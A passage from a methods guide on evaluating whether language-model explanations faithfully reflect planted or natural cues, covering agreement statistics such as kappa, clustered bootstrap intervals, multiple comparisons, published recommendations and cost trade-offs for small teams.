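For each pair of tests and each data type, the report should give all four counts, both pass rates, raw agreement and kappa with an interval. The table in step 6 has pass rates of 55% for the lexical check and 35% for the judge, agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.42. The counts also show that in 50 of the 60 disagreements the explanation passed only the lexical check, which kappa alone would not show.

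A single figure for all the data can be badly misleading. In this example, tests A and B are unrelated on both data types:

| Data | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 82% | 0 |
| Artificial cue | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Combined | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 82% | 0.64 |

The combined kappa is 0.64 only because both tests pass most explanations in one set and few in the other. Within each set, the tests agree no more often than expected by chance.

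Several explanations come from the same review, and confidence intervals must account for this. The bootstrap should draw whole reviews and keep every version of each one drawn. Ignoring this grouping can make results look far too precise. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without grouping. On another, the difference was only 10%.

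Researchers can use the same resamples to compute an interval for the difference in kappa between two data types. An interval that includes zero does not show that agreement is the same. To show that, researchers need to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.1, and check that the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With 200 influenced cases per data type, the interval will usually extend beyond that range.

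Three tests and three data types give nine kappas and nine differences between data types, so one or two may look significant by chance. Researchers should name one main comparison beforehand or adjust for the number of comparisons they make. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes such adjustments, along with standard errors for grouped data and sample-size calculations. Its sample-size formula is for differences between two rates, so choosing a sample size for kappa still requires a short simulation.

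The classifier's prompt, the judge's prompt, the word-matching patterns, the pass marks and the individual results should be public. Without them, nobody can tell whether another study got a different result because of its data or its tests.

### How does this compare with published advice?

Young makes four recommendations: describe the classification method in full, apply at least two methods to the same data, report a range instead of one number, and be cautious when comparing papers. The protocol follows all four but treats the range as a supplement. Young's suggested wording, that faithfulness is 69.7% to 82.6% depending on how strict the method is, is less misleading than either figure alone. But the range isn't a confidence interval, and the true rate could lie outside it if all the methods miss the same thing. The range also doesn't show how much the gap between methods varies by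 kind of hint.

Basu and Chakraborty similarly recommend altering the text in at least two ways, comparing explanations with random ones, and treating disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation's quality. Treating disagreement this way is reasonable when both alterations are meant to measure the same thing. The lexical check and the judge may instead disagree because they test different claims, as listed in step 1. For attributions, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist based on each method's assumptions.

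Some of these steps have stronger support than others. Experiments on explanations directly support fixing the prompts, using random comparisons and reporting separate results for each kind of cue. The evidence for matched texts is narrower, since the translation experiment used only one explanation test and so did not measure agreement between tests. The advice on labelling each data type separately comes from judges that marked exam answers. The sample sizes, the weighting of disagreements and the resampling by review rest on standard statistics that apply to any yes/no test. We found no study that has carried out the whole protocol, so its practical problems are unknown.

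### What can a small team leave out?

Using the LLM judge would cost about $3 for 600 influenced cases, or about $57 for all 12,000 explanations, based on the $48.99 Young paid for 10,276 judgements. Human reading takes longer. If two people each label 100 explanations per data type, they make 600 decisions, which is ten hours of work at one minute each.

The choice of behavioural test can change the computing time by orders of magnitude. Zaman and Srivastava finished their Filler Tokens runs within minutes. A test that makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps took hours or days, and in extreme cases more than a week.

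The supply of original reviews is likely to limit the study, because a natural remark may change very few labels. If it changes 1% of them, finding 200 influenced cases would take 20,000 suitable reviews, and there may not be that many. A small team could instead compare unfiltered samples of the original and altered reviews. This would measure agreement on ordinary explanations, most of them for labels that the remark didn't change, but would reveal little about how well the tests detect omissions.

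I would drop the artificial cue first, since the original reviews and the fluent cue are enough to compare natural remarks with planted ones. The team could drop the behavioural test next if it only wants to know whether word matching can replace a judge. It could also settle for 100 influenced cases and accept an interval about 40% wider. I would keep the rerun without a remark, the four counts and a few dozen human labels on the disagreements, because they take little work and without them the team could not separate noise and misreading from a real difference between the tests.
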